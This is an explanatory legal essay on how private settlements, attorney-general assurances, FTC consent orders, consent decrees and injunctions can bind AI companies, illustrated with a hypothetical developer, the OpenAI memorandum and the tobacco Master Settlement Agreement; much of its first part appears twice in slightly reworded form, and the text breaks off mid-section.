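# Lawsuits, settlements and consent decrees as a source of rules for AI companies

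## What kinds of settlement can bind a company, and how firmly?

Some of the most specific duties of AI companies in the United States come from agreements that ended or prevented lawsuits, rather than from laws about AI. More such agreements are likely. On 26 August 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general over claims that its social media platforms are addictive and harm children. (An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, who can sue companies on behalf of the public and supervises charities.) Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said the same day that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern", and Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected mounting pressure on chatbot developers.

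A settlement is an agreement in which one side gives up a legal claim in return for something from the other. Companies usually pay money, and often they also accept conduct terms, which set out what the company must do or stop doing. In some fields, cases ordinarily end in settlement. Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, cites a count of federal antitrust cases from 1955 to 1967, 81% of which the Department of Justice settled by consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as its own order.

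A legislature passes a statute to govern an industry, but rules that come from settlements are by-products of the parties' efforts to end a lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *United States v. Armour & Co.* (1971), and repeated in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), that a consent decree has no purpose of its own. On this view, the parties have generally opposed purposes, and the text contains as much of each as their bargaining power and skill could obtain. That makes it harder to decide years later whether a promise about one product covers the next, because the judge has the wording both sides accepted but no shared purpose, like a legislature's, to help interpret it.

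Suppose a developer called Larkspur promises to test every new model for the ability to break into computer systems before releasing it, but a year later releases a model without the test. The consequences depend on the kind of document that contains the promise. The comparison below lists the five relevant kinds from weakest to strongest in legal force. Contempt means disobeying a court order, which a judge can punish with fines and, for individuals, jail.

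| Instrument | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs | Who reviews it before it takes effect | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private settlement contract | The parties who signed it | A new lawsuit, usually in a state court | Usually nobody | On its own terms, or when the parties agree |
| Memorandum or assurance given to an attorney general | The attorney general | A new lawsuit; in some states the breach counts as evidence of lawbreaking | The attorney general; in Texas also a judge | Usually by agreement; in Texas a court can also void an assurance for good cause |
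| FTC consent order | The federal government | Civil penalties | The full Federal Trade Commission | On the date in the order, or when the Commission changes it |
| Consent decree | The parties, before the court that entered it | Contempt | A judge | On the date in the decree, or when the court ends it |
| Injunction after trial | The winning party, before the court that issued it | Contempt | A judge, after hearing evidence; appeal courts if the company appeals | On the date in the injunction, or when a court lifts or reverses it |

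### A contract between the parties

Suppose a hospital sued Larkspur after a break-in, and Larkspur promised to test as part of the contract that ended the case. Brewer points out in *The Attorney General's Settlement Authority and the Separation of Powers* that such contracts usually need no judge's approval and that they do not appear on the court's public docket. The main exceptions are settlements that affect people who did not sign, such as the members of a class action. If Larkspur skips the test, the hospital can sue for breach of contract, but it may not learn that Larkspur did so. Generally, nobody else can sue.

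If the first case was in federal court, the judge who presided over it often cannot order Larkspur to keep its word. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life Ins. Co. of America* (1994) explains why. Guardian Life had ended its agency agreement with Kokkonen, who sued. After closing arguments, the two sides reached an oral settlement and recited its substance to the judge in chambers. They then filed a short document dismissing the case, which the judge signed under the words "It is so ordered." The document did not mention the settlement. When the parties disagreed about whether Kokkonen had to return certain files, Guardian Life went back to the same judge, who enforced the settlement, claiming an "inherent power" to do so.

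The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Federal courts have only the powers that the Constitution and statutes give them, and no statute gives them power over a contract dispute merely because the contract settled a federal case. Courts have some inherent power to protect their own orders, but this judge had ordered only that the suit be dismissed, and the dispute over files did not disturb that order. The judge had known of the settlement terms and approved them, but approval does not make terms part of an order. Guardian Life's claim was an ordinary contract claim that belonged in state court unless there was a separate basis for federal jurisdiction.

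The parties can easily fix this before the case is dismissed by asking the judge to write the terms into the dismissal order or to keep jurisdiction over the agreement. A later breach then violates the order itself. If the order includes a sentence to that effect, the other side can take Larkspur back to a judge who already has power over the company instead of filing a new contract suit.

### A promise to an attorney general

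An attorney general who believes that a company has broken the law can accept a written promise instead of suing. New York calls this an assurance of discontinuance. Under section 63 of the state's Executive Law (New York State Senate, *General duties*, 2025), evidence that a company violated its assurance is prima facie proof, in any later civil case, that it violated the underlying law, which means the proof suffices unless the other side rebuts it. So if Larkspur gave its promise to settle a claim of consumer deception, the attorney general would still have to sue, but the missing test would count as proof of deception unless Larkspur rebutted it.

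Texas has a similar device, but a district court must approve each assurance under the state's statute, which FindLaw reproduces as *Voluntary Compliance* (2024). An assurance is not an admission of guilt, and a breach is again prima facie evidence of a violation. The state may reopen the matter at any time, and individuals mostly keep their right to sue.

Texas has already used this device on an AI company. On 18 September 2024, the state announced an agreement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas firm whose software drafts clinical notes, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. Texas thought the figure was probably wrong. The resulting assurance binds only Pieces,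 but its rule about measuring AI accuracy is fairly precise. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces had to either clearly disclose what its accuracy metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them.

State officials choose how binding a settlement to seek. New York's enforcers generally negotiate either an assurance or a consent order, depending on the type and severity of the misconduct, according to Kelley Drye's *What We Learned from … New York*. The choice therefore partly reflects how seriously the state took the case.

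A memorandum of understanding is less standardised. The most important one for AI is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, signed on 27 October 2025 (the OpenAI memorandum). California's attorney general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for a series of commitments. One of them resembles Larkspur's promise: the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, keeps the authority to require safety measures, including halting a model's release. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing. The attorney general reserved all rights. The memorandum contains no penalty clause, and no judge signed it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, dealt with the same restructuring through a Statement of No Objection, which the Delaware Department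 of Justice announced in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

If Larkspur had made its promise in a memorandum like California's, the attorney general would have to bring the dispute to the San Francisco court and show that releasing the model broke the agreement. The memorandum doesn't make a breach prima facie proof of a legal violation, as it would be in New York or Texas. The judge could then order Larkspur to run the test, and Larkspur would be in contempt only if it disobeyed that order. In effect, the company could break its promise once without penalty, unless the attorney general had some other power to use against it. The attorney general does have other powers over a charity like OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which is a large part of why such a memorandum carries weight.

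### An order from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, can issue a cease-and-desist order itself after a trial inside the agency (Collins, 2024, *Merger Antitrust Law*), while the Department of Justice has to ask a federal judge for an order. A company can avoid the FTC trial by accepting a consent order. The agency then issues a complaint but takes no evidence and makes no findings of fact, and the company admits no violation. The full Commission has to approve the consent order.

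Larkspur might come under such an order if it had advertised its models as safe and the FTC thought the claim false. After the untested release, the government could seek civil penalties for breach of the order without proving that the original advertisement was false. The order binds Larkspur more firmly than an assurance would, because the breach itself can lead to penalties. But the breach would not be contempt, because the order comes from an agency rather than a judge.

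### A consent decree

If the state had sued Larkspur and the judge had entered the promise as a consent decree, the state would go back to the same court and show that the order existed and that Larkspur disobeyed it. According to Brewer, a court that finds a company in contempt can fine it until it complies or make it compensate anyone its disobedience harmed, and can also treat the breach as criminal. A brief that the Supreme Court quoted in *Local No. 93* adds that the party enforcing a decree need not prove the facts that make an ordinary contract valid, and that disputes stay in one court with a flexible set of remedies.

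Brewer finds courts "remarkably unwilling" to fine federal agencies or credibly threaten to jail their officials, and concludes that agencies comply mostly because of professional norms and shame. This evidence applies only partly to companies. Larkspur would have to pay a fine itself, while an agency's fine can come out of a general government fund, and judges have less reason to hesitate over punishing a private firm than another branch of government. Still, the evidence is a reason not to assume that judges will use their power to punish a company.

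A consent decree is partly a contract and partly a judgment, and *Local No. 93* shows why the contractual part matters. The Vanguards, an organisation of minority firefighters, had sued Cleveland for discriminating in promotions, and the city agreed to a decree with four-year promotion quotas. The firefighters' union objected, citing a sentence in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act that barred any "order of the court" requiring the promotion of someone whom the employer had passed over for reasons other than discrimination. The quotas could benefit people who were not themselves victims of discrimination, so the union argued that no court could order them, even by consent.

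The Supreme Court held that a court may enter a consent decree that gives broader relief than it could have awarded after a trial. Congress had limited what judges could force on employers, but that limit did not apply because the obligations in a consent decree come from the parties' agreement.

A consent decree must resolve a dispute that the court has power to hear, fall within the general scope of the complaint, and further the aims of the law behind it. It may not require anything unlawful or impose duties on someone who has not consented. People who have joined the case may present evidence and object, as the union did, but they cannot veto the decree. Justice White, dissenting, thought the majority had avoided the real question of whether the quotas themselves violated Title VII. Justice O'Connor joined the majority but stressed that the holding was narrow, since employees disadvantaged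 by the quotas could still challenge them under other provisions.

The case concerned a city, and the principle has rarely been used against companies. Collins says it is not well known in antitrust circles and can recall only one merger that might have raised it. When Thomson bought West, a rival legal publisher, in the 1990s, the Justice Department insisted that the merged firm license West's page numbers to anyone who wanted them. Collins, Thomson's lead lawyer, thought this requirement was unrelated to the competition problem, and so something a court could not order after trial. The judge found that it was related, which left the principle untested. The principle still matters for AI companies because a developer can consent to a decree that requires it to test its models before release, even if no statute does, as long as testing has a fair connection to the complaint.

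Courts review some settlements more closely than others. In federal antitrust cases, the Tunney Act requires the court to ask whether a consent decree is in the public interest. Garrett, in *The public interest in corporate settlements*, finds that standards of review vary widely between fields of law and that the public interest is "too readily presumed" when government bodies settle with corporations.

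### An injunction after trial

An injunction is a court's order to do something or to stop doing it. Breaching one is contempt of court, as with a consent decree. An injunction issued after a trial rests on a finding that the company broke the law. It ranks above a decree because it does not require the company's consent, although the company can appeal.

A judgment won at trial may well require less of a company than a settlement would. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a case about prison conditions, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that plaintiffs who win at trial get what the law requires, which may be less than they hoped for, while a settlement may give them more. If a state proved at trial that Larkspur had lied about its safety testing, the judge would naturally order it to stop lying. It is much less certain that the judge could also make Larkspur test every future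 model. This is one reason a plaintiff with a strong case might still prefer to settle, even though a judgment is the firmest way to bind a company.

### When a court will change a decree

Decrees and injunctions can last for decades, and circumstances may change in that time. In federal courts, a party can seek relief under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. As the U.S. Department of Justice summarises it, a court may relieve a party from a judgment that the party has satisfied, that rests on an earlier judgment since overturned, or whose continued application "is no longer equitable". The last ground is the one that matters for terms governing conduct. The party must file the motion within a reasonable time, but that can be many years. The law firm Foley & Lardner reported in *Seventh Circuit Uses Fed. R. Civ. P. 60(b)(5)* (2014) that an appeals court had used the rule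 to reopen a 23-year-old judgment. State courts follow their own rules, many of them similar.

For most of the twentieth century, the standard for changing a consent decree was very high. In *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932), meatpackers wanted to loosen a 1920 decree that kept them out of other food businesses, and the Supreme Court required them to show "grievous wrong". *Rufo* relaxed this standard. A court had found Boston's old jail unconstitutional, and in 1979 the inmates and the officials agreed to a decree for a new one with 309 single rooms. The plan assumed that the number of male prisoners would fall from 245 to 226, but it rose. By 1989 the sheriff wanted to put two men in each of 197 cells, which would have raised the jail's capacity to 610 male detainees. The trial judge refused, applying *Swift* and adding that single cells were perhaps the most important thing the inmates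 had won.

The Supreme Court sent the case back with a more flexible test. A party that wants to modify a decree must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and the new terms must fit that change. A change in facts can qualify if it makes compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing the decree would harm the public interest. Inconvenience alone is not enough. A party that expected the change when it signed has a heavy burden. To get relief anyway, it must persuade the judge that it signed honestly and has seriously tried to obey.

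*Rufo* was about reforming a public institution, and the Court relied on the public's interest in well-run institutions. Goldfarb found that in 1997 the lower courts were divided on whether the softer test also helps companies. The answer matters a great deal to Larkspur. Suppose that testing a model took a week when Larkspur signed and now takes three months, because the models can do so much more. Under *Swift*, Larkspur would have almost no chance of relief. Under *Rufo*, it could argue that compliance had become far more onerous, and the state would reply that any AI developer expects its models to become more capable. I think the state would probably win that argument, though a developer could fairly say that it expected better models but not how much longer they would take to test.

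## What kinds of settlement can bind a company, and how firmly?

Some of the most specific duties AI companies now have in the United States come from agreements that ended or prevented lawsuits, rather than from laws about AI. More such agreements are likely. On 26 August 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general over claims that its social media platforms are addictive and harm children. (An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, who can sue companies on behalf of the public and supervises charities.) Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said the same day that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern", and Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected mounting pressure on chatbot developers.

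In a settlement, one side gives up a legal claim and the other gives something in return. Companies usually pay money, and they often also accept conduct terms, which set out what the company must do or stop doing. In some fields, cases ordinarily end in settlement. According to a count cited in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb, 1997), the Department of Justice settled 81% of federal antitrust cases from 1955 to 1967 by consent decree, which is a settlement that a court enters as its own order.

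Parties settle a lawsuit to end it, and any rule that results is a by-product, whereas a legislature passes a statute in order to govern an industry. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *United States v. Armour & Co.* (1971), and repeated in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), that a consent decree has no purpose of its own. The parties' purposes are generally opposed, and the text reflects as much of each as their bargaining power and skill could obtain. This causes difficulty years later, when a judge has to decide whether a promise about one product covers the next and has the wording both sides accepted, rather than a legislature's purpose, as a guide.

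Suppose an invented developer, Larkspur, promises to test every new model for the ability to break into computer systems before releasing it, and a year later releases a model without the test. What happens next depends on the kind of document that contains the promise. The comparison below lists the five main kinds from weakest to strongest in legal force. In it, "contempt" means disobeying a court order, which a judge can punish with fines and, for individuals, jail.

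| Instrument | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs | Who reviews it before it takes effect | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private settlement contract | The parties who signed it | A new lawsuit, usually in a state court | Usually nobody | On its own terms, or when the parties agree |
| Memorandum or assurance given to an attorney general | The attorney general | A new lawsuit; in some states the breach counts as evidence of lawbreaking | The attorney general; in Texas also a judge | Usually by agreement; in Texas a court can also void an assurance for good cause |
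| FTC consent order | The federal government | Civil penalties | The full Federal Trade Commission | On the date in the order, or when the Commission changes it |
| Consent decree | The parties, before the court that entered it | Contempt | A judge | On the date in the decree, or when the court ends it |
| Injunction after trial | The winning party, before the court that issued it | Contempt | A judge, after hearing evidence; appeal courts if the company appeals | On the date in the injunction, or when a court lifts or reverses it |

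### A contract between the parties

Suppose a hospital sued Larkspur after a break-in, and the contract that settled the case includes the promise to test. Such contracts usually need no judge's approval and do not appear on the court's public docket, as Brewer points out in *The Attorney General’s Settlement Authority and the Separation of Powers*. The main exceptions are settlements that affect people who did not sign, such as the members of a class action. If Larkspur skips the test, generally only the hospital can sue for breach of contract, and the hospital may not learn that the test was skipped.

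A federal judge who presided over a lawsuit often cannot order a company like Larkspur to keep the promises it made to settle it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life Ins. Co. of America* (1994) explains why. Guardian Life had ended its agency agreement with Kokkonen, who sued. After closing arguments, the two sides reached an oral settlement and recited its substance to the judge in chambers. They then filed a short document that dismissed the case but did not mention the settlement, and the judge signed it under the words "It is so ordered." When the parties disagreed about whether Kokkonen had to return certain files, Guardian Life went back to the same court, which enforced the settlement, claiming an "inherent power" to do so.

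The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Federal courts have only the powers that the Constitution and statutes give them, and no statute gives them jurisdiction over a contract dispute merely because the contract settled a federal case. Courts have some inherent power to protect their own orders, but this judge had ordered only that the suit be dismissed, and the dispute over files did not interfere with that order. The judge had known of the settlement terms and approved them, but approval does not make the terms part of the order. Guardian Life's claim was an ordinary contract claim that belonged in state court unless there was a separate basis for federal jurisdiction.

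The parties can easily fix this before the case is dismissed by asking the judge to write the terms into the dismissal order or to keep jurisdiction over the agreement. A later breach then violates the order itself. One added sentence in Larkspur's dismissal order would let the other side return to a judge who already has power over the company, instead of filing a new contract suit.

### A promise to an attorney general

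An attorney general who believes that a company has broken the law can accept a written promise instead of suing. New York calls this an assurance of discontinuance. Under section 63 of the state's Executive Law (New York State Senate, *General duties*, 2025), evidence that a company violated its assurance is prima facie proof, in any later civil case, that it violated the underlying law. Such proof suffices unless the other side rebuts it. So if Larkspur gave its promise to settle a claim of consumer deception, the attorney general would still have to sue, but the missing test would count as proof of deception unless Larkspur showed otherwise.

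Texas has a similar device, but its statute, which FindLaw reproduces as *Voluntary Compliance* (2024), requires a district court to approve each assurance. An assurance is not an admission of guilt, and breaching one is again prima facie evidence of a violation. The state may reopen the matter at any time, and individuals mostly keep their own right to sue.

Texas has already used this kind of settlement with an AI company. On 18 September 2024, the state announced an agreement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas firm whose software drafts clinical notes (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. Texas thought the figure was probably wrong. The resulting assurance binds only Pieces, but it sets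 a fairly precise rule about measuring AI accuracy. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company must either clearly disclose what its accuracy metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them.

State officials choose how firm a settlement to seek. New York's enforcers generally negotiate either an assurance or a consent order, depending on the severity and type of misconduct, according to Kelley Drye's *What We Learned from … New York*. The use of an assurance therefore partly reflects how seriously the state took the case.

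A memorandum of understanding is less standardised. The most important one for AI is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, dated 27 October 2025. California's attorney general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for a series of commitments. One resembles Larkspur's promise: the Safety and Security Committee, part of OpenAI's nonprofit board, keeps the authority to require safety measures and even to halt a model's release. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing. The attorney general reserved all rights. The memorandum has no penalty clause, and no judge signed it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, dealt with the same restructuring through a Statement of No Objection, which the Delaware Department of Justice announced in *AG Jennings completes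 review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

If Larkspur had made its promise in a memorandum like California's, the attorney general would have to bring the dispute to the San Francisco court and show that releasing the model broke the agreement. The memorandum has no prima facie rule, like those in New York and Texas, to make this easier. The judge could then order Larkspur to run the test, and Larkspur would be in contempt only if it disobeyed that order. The company might therefore be able to break its promise once without penalty, unless the attorney general had some other power to use against it. The attorney general does have other powers over a charity such as OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which is a large part of why such a memorandum carries weight.

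### An order from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency for consumer protection and competition. *Merger Antitrust Law* (Collins, 2024) explains that the FTC can issue a cease-and-desist order itself after a trial inside the agency, while the Department of Justice has to ask a federal judge for an order. A company can avoid the FTC trial by accepting a consent order, which the full Commission has to approve. In that case, the agency issues a complaint but takes no evidence and makes no findings of fact, and the company admits no violation.

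Larkspur might come under an FTC order if it had advertised its models as safe and the FTC thought the claim false. After the untested release, the government could seek civil penalties for breach of the order without having to prove that the original advertisement was false. The order is firmer than an assurance because the breach itself can lead to a financial penalty. It is still weaker than a judge's order because breaching an agency's order is not contempt.

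### A consent decree

If a state had sued Larkspur and the judge had entered the promise as a consent decree, the state would go back to the same court and show that Larkspur had disobeyed the order. According to Brewer, a court can punish contempt with a fine that continues until the company complies, or make the company compensate whoever its disobedience harmed. It can also treat the breach as criminal. According to a brief that the Supreme Court quoted in *Local No. 93*, the party enforcing a decree can skip much of the proof that an ordinary contract claim needs, and disputes stay in one court with flexible remedies.

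Brewer finds courts "remarkably unwilling" to fine federal officials or credibly threaten them with prison, and concludes that officials comply mainly because of norms and shame. This evidence applies less neatly to companies, because a fine on Larkspur comes out of its own money and judges have less reason to hesitate over a private firm than over another branch of government. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a court will punish a company just because it can.

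A decree is partly a contract and partly a judgment, and *Local No. 93* shows why the contractual part matters. The Vanguards, an organisation of minority firefighters, sued Cleveland for discriminating in promotions, and the city agreed to a decree that set promotion quotas for four years. The firefighters' union objected, citing a sentence in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act that barred any "order of the court" requiring an employer to promote someone it had passed over for reasons other than discrimination. The union argued that because the quotas could benefit people who were not themselves victims of discrimination, no court could order them, even by consent.

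The Supreme Court disagreed. Congress had limited what judges could force on employers, but that limit did not apply to a consent decree because its obligations come from the parties' agreement. A court may therefore enter a decree that gives broader relief than it could have awarded after a trial.

A court can approve a consent decree only if it has power to hear the dispute and the decree falls within the general scope of the complaint and furthers the aims of the law behind it. The decree may not require anything unlawful or impose duties on someone who has not consented. People who have joined the case may present evidence and object, as the union did, but they cannot veto the decree. Justice White, dissenting, thought the majority had avoided the real question of whether the quotas themselves broke Title VII. Justice O'Connor joined the majority but stressed that the holding was narrow,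 since employees who lost out could still challenge the quotas under other provisions.

The case concerned a city, and the principle has rarely been used against companies. Collins says it is not well known in antitrust circles and recalls only one merger that might have raised it. When Thomson bought West, a rival legal publisher, in the 1990s, the Justice Department insisted that the merged firm license West's page numbers to anyone who wanted them. Collins, who was Thomson's lead lawyer, thought this requirement was unrelated to the competition problem, so a court could not have ordered it after trial. The judge found that it was related, which left the principle untested. The principle is still important for AI companies, because a developer can consent to a decree that requires it to test its models before release even if no statute does, so long as testing has a fair connection to the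 complaint.

Judges review some settlements more closely than others. In federal antitrust cases, the Tunney Act requires the court to determine whether a consent decree is in the public interest. Garrett finds in *The public interest in corporate settlements* that standards of review vary between fields of law, and that the public interest is often "too readily presumed" when government bodies settle with corporations.

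### An injunction after trial

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. An injunction issued after a trial rests on a finding that the company broke the law. Violating it is contempt of court, as with a consent decree. It ranks higher than a decree because the court can impose it without the company's consent, although the company can appeal.

A court order won at trial is the firmest instrument, but it may well require less of a company than a settlement would. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a case about jail conditions, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that plaintiffs who litigate to the end and win get what the law requires, which may be less than they hoped for, while a settlement may give them more. If a state proved at trial that Larkspur had lied about its safety testing, the natural order would be to stop lying. It is much less certain that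 the judge could also make Larkspur test every future model. This is one reason a plaintiff with a strong case might still prefer to settle.

### When a court will change a decree

Decrees and injunctions sometimes last for decades, and circumstances can change in that time. In federal courts, a party can seek relief under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. As the U.S. Department of Justice summarises it, a court may relieve a party from a judgment that the party has satisfied, that rests on an earlier judgment which a court has since overturned, or whose continued application "is no longer equitable". The last ground matters most for conduct terms. The party must file the motion within a reasonable time, which can be long. The law firm Foley & Lardner reported in *Seventh Circuit Uses Fed. R. Civ. P. 60(b)(5)* (2014) that an appeals court had used the rule to reopen a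 23-year-old judgment. State courts follow their own rules, many of them similar.

For decades, courts set a very high bar for changing a consent decree. In *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932), meatpackers wanted to loosen a 1920 decree that kept them out of other food businesses, and the Supreme Court required them to show "grievous wrong". Later courts applied that phrase broadly until *Rufo* limited its use. In that case, a court had found conditions at Boston's old jail unconstitutional, and in 1979 the inmates and the officials agreed to a decree for a new jail with 309 single rooms. The plan assumed that the number of male prisoners would fall from 245 to 226, but it rose. By 1989 the sheriff wanted to put two men in each of 197 cells, which would have raised the jail's capacity to 610 male detainees. The trial judge refused, applying *Swift* and adding that single cells were perhaps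 the most important thing the inmates had sought.

The Supreme Court sent the case back with a more flexible test. A party that wants to modify the decree must show a significant change in facts or in law, and the new terms must fit that change. A change in facts can qualify if it makes compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing the decree as written would harm the public interest. Inconvenience alone is not enough. A party that saw the change coming and signed anyway has the heavy burden of convincing the court that it agreed in good faith, made a reasonable effort to comply and still deserves relief.

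*Rufo* was about reforming a public institution, and the Court relied on the public's interest in well-run institutions. In 1997, Goldfarb found the lower courts divided on whether companies can also use its softer test. Suppose that testing a model took a week when Larkspur signed and now takes three months, because the models can do so much more. Under *Swift*, Larkspur would have almost no chance of relief. Under *Rufo*, it could argue that compliance had become far more onerous, and the state would reply that any AI developer expects its models to become more capable. The state probably has the stronger argument, though Larkspur could fairly answer that it foresaw the progress but not how much longer testing would take.

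A change in the law can be a stronger reason to modify a decree than a change in the facts. *Local No. 93* recounts *Railway Employees v. Wright* (1961), in which a decree forbade railway unions from making membership compulsory, as the statute then did. Congress later amended the statute to permit compulsory membership, and the Supreme Court held that the trial judge was wrong to leave the decree unchanged. A new act of Congress could likewise be grounds for modifying a decree about AI.

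### Durability and legitimacy

A promise's legal force does not determine whether a company keeps it, since a company may honor a contract and defy a decree. An obligation is durable if the company obeyed it, if someone enforced it when the company did not, and if it outlasted changes of officials, owners and technology. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company obeyed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reviewed the company's compliance in September 2026 and found that much of the relevant information was not public. Enforcement depends on who holds office, and the attorney general who negotiated a memorandum may have a successor with other priorities. Changes in technology are a particular hazard for obligations on AI companies. Larkspur's promise covers models that it releases, but not a powerful model that it uses only inside the company.

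Legitimacy concerns whether a bargain between a few parties deserves to work as a rule. It has five criteria:

- **Legal authority:** the official who obtained the promise had the power to ask for it.
- **Public terms:** anyone can read what the company agreed to. Brewer's own proposals for federal settlements begin with publishing them and the reasons for them.
- **A hearing for those affected:** people outside the bargain could object before it took effect, as the union did in Cleveland.
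- **Independent review:** someone who did not negotiate the bargain, normally a judge, examined it.
- **An answerable official:** voters or a legislature can hold somebody responsible for the result.

Larkspur's contract with the hospital meets almost none of these, while a decree that a judge entered after a public hearing can meet all five. The OpenAI memorandum falls in between, because its terms are public and California's attorney general is an elected official with statutory power over charities, but no judge reviewed it. Some scholars object to making policy by settlement even where the procedure is good. A promise can also pass one of the two tests and fail the other. If Larkspur kept its word to the hospital for twenty years under a contract nobody else had read, the promise would be about as durable as such promises get but would have very little legitimacy as a rule.

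## What did the tobacco Master Settlement Agreement change, and what has lasted?

The tobacco Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998 is probably the best test of whether a settlement can govern a whole American industry, because it has been in force for 28 years. It grew out of a new kind of lawsuit, brought by states rather than smokers. Smokers who sued cigarette companies had nearly always lost, partly because juries held them responsible for choosing to smoke. In May 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued on behalf of the state. Mississippi had paid to treat sick smokers through Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and Moore argued that a smoker's choice was no defence to a claim by taxpayers. More than 40 states eventually filed their own suits.

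### From the failed 1997 deal to the 1998 agreement

In June 1997, a group of attorneys general and the largest tobacco companies announced a national deal. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return, they wanted protection from class actions and from punitive damages for their past conduct. The deal needed legislation, because only Congress could give a federal agency new powers or take away the rights of smokers who had not signed the agreement. In the Senate, a bill sponsored by John McCain raised the payment to about $516 billion, and senators removed most of the legal protection. The companies turned against the bill, and it failed in June 1998.

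Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had meanwhile settled separately. The other 46 states negotiated a narrower agreement that left out both FDA regulation and immunity from private suits, so it did not need action by Congress. According to *The Master Settlement Agreement*, a page by the National Association of Attorneys General, 52 state and territory attorneys general signed the agreement with the four largest tobacco companies. The states gave up their claims over the companies' past conduct and any future claims for the cost of treating smokers. Individual smokers kept the right to sue for their own injuries.

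### What the companies agreed to

Public copies of the agreement include R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024) and the California Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement*. The four original companies owe the states a payment every April "in perpetuity". The base amount was $4.5 billion in 2000, rose to $8 billion by 2004, and has been $9 billion since 2018. Each company pays according to its current market share, and one that sells no cigarettes in a given year owes nothing the following year.

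Several adjustments change the base amount before any state receives money. The two largest are for inflation and cigarette sales. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*, inflation raises the payments by at least 3% a year, while falling sales reduce them. At 3% a year the payments would double in about 24 years if sales held steady, but sales have fallen steeply. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer argued in 1998 that tobacco deals of this kind were really tax increases that smokers would pay, because the amount owed depends on current cigarette sales, not on past harm.

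The conduct terms mostly concern marketing, and many are precise. The companies gave up billboards, advertisements on public transport and signs in stadiums. They may not pay to have their products appear in films, or sell clothing that carries a cigarette brand. Each may sponsor one event or series a year under a brand name, but not a concert or a team game in the major sports. They may not use cartoons, which the agreement defines to include depictions that give animals human traits or give characters powers such as X-ray vision. The definition names Joe Camel, the cartoon camel that R.J. Reynolds had used to sell cigarettes. One broad rule also bars the companies from taking any action "directly or indirectly" to target people under 18.

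The settlement required the companies to close three industry bodies: the Council for Tobacco Research, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm. The companies may never revive the Council for Tobacco Research in any form. They also had to post the documents they had produced in the state lawsuits on public websites, and add documents from new cases until June 2010. The University of California, San Francisco now holds a searchable archive of more than 14 million industry documents, which historians and later plaintiffs have used heavily.

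Some terms restrict the companies' political activity. They promised not to oppose certain state proposals to keep cigarettes from minors, though they could still oppose taxes. They also promised not to support any federal law that would "preempt, override, abrogate or diminish" a state's rights under the agreement. (Federal law preempts state law when it displaces it.) Companies that signed therefore could not ask Congress to free them from the agreement.

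Finally, the companies paid for a new foundation to discourage smoking, first named the American Legacy Foundation and now called Truth Initiative. It was to receive $25 million a year for ten years and another $1.45 billion, before adjustments, between 1999 and 2003 for public education. After that, the companies owed $300 million a year only if the manufacturers in the agreement together held at least 99.05% of the market. Their share fell below that, so the large payments stopped after 2003. The foundation could not lobby or use its education fund for any "personal attack" on a person or company. Lorillard, one of the four companies that originally signed the agreement, claimed that the foundation's advertisements broke the rule against personal attacks, but Delaware's Supreme Court sided with the foundation in 2006.

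The agreement is a contract, but each state also took it to its own court, which entered a consent decree and kept jurisdiction over both the agreement and the decree. That avoided the problem in *Kokkonen*, where the judge had kept no power over the settlement. A state that suspects a breach of the contract must normally give 30 days' notice before asking the court to order compliance. If the company disobeys the order, the court can impose fines or other sanctions. For a breach of the decree, the state can directly seek the remedies the decree provides. The companies also paid $50 million into an enforcement fund, and for seven years states with reasonable cause could inspect company records and interview staff.

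### How it reached companies that never signed

A settlement binds only the parties that sign it. The four large companies planned to recover their payments by charging more for cigarettes, so a small manufacturer that stayed out could undercut them.

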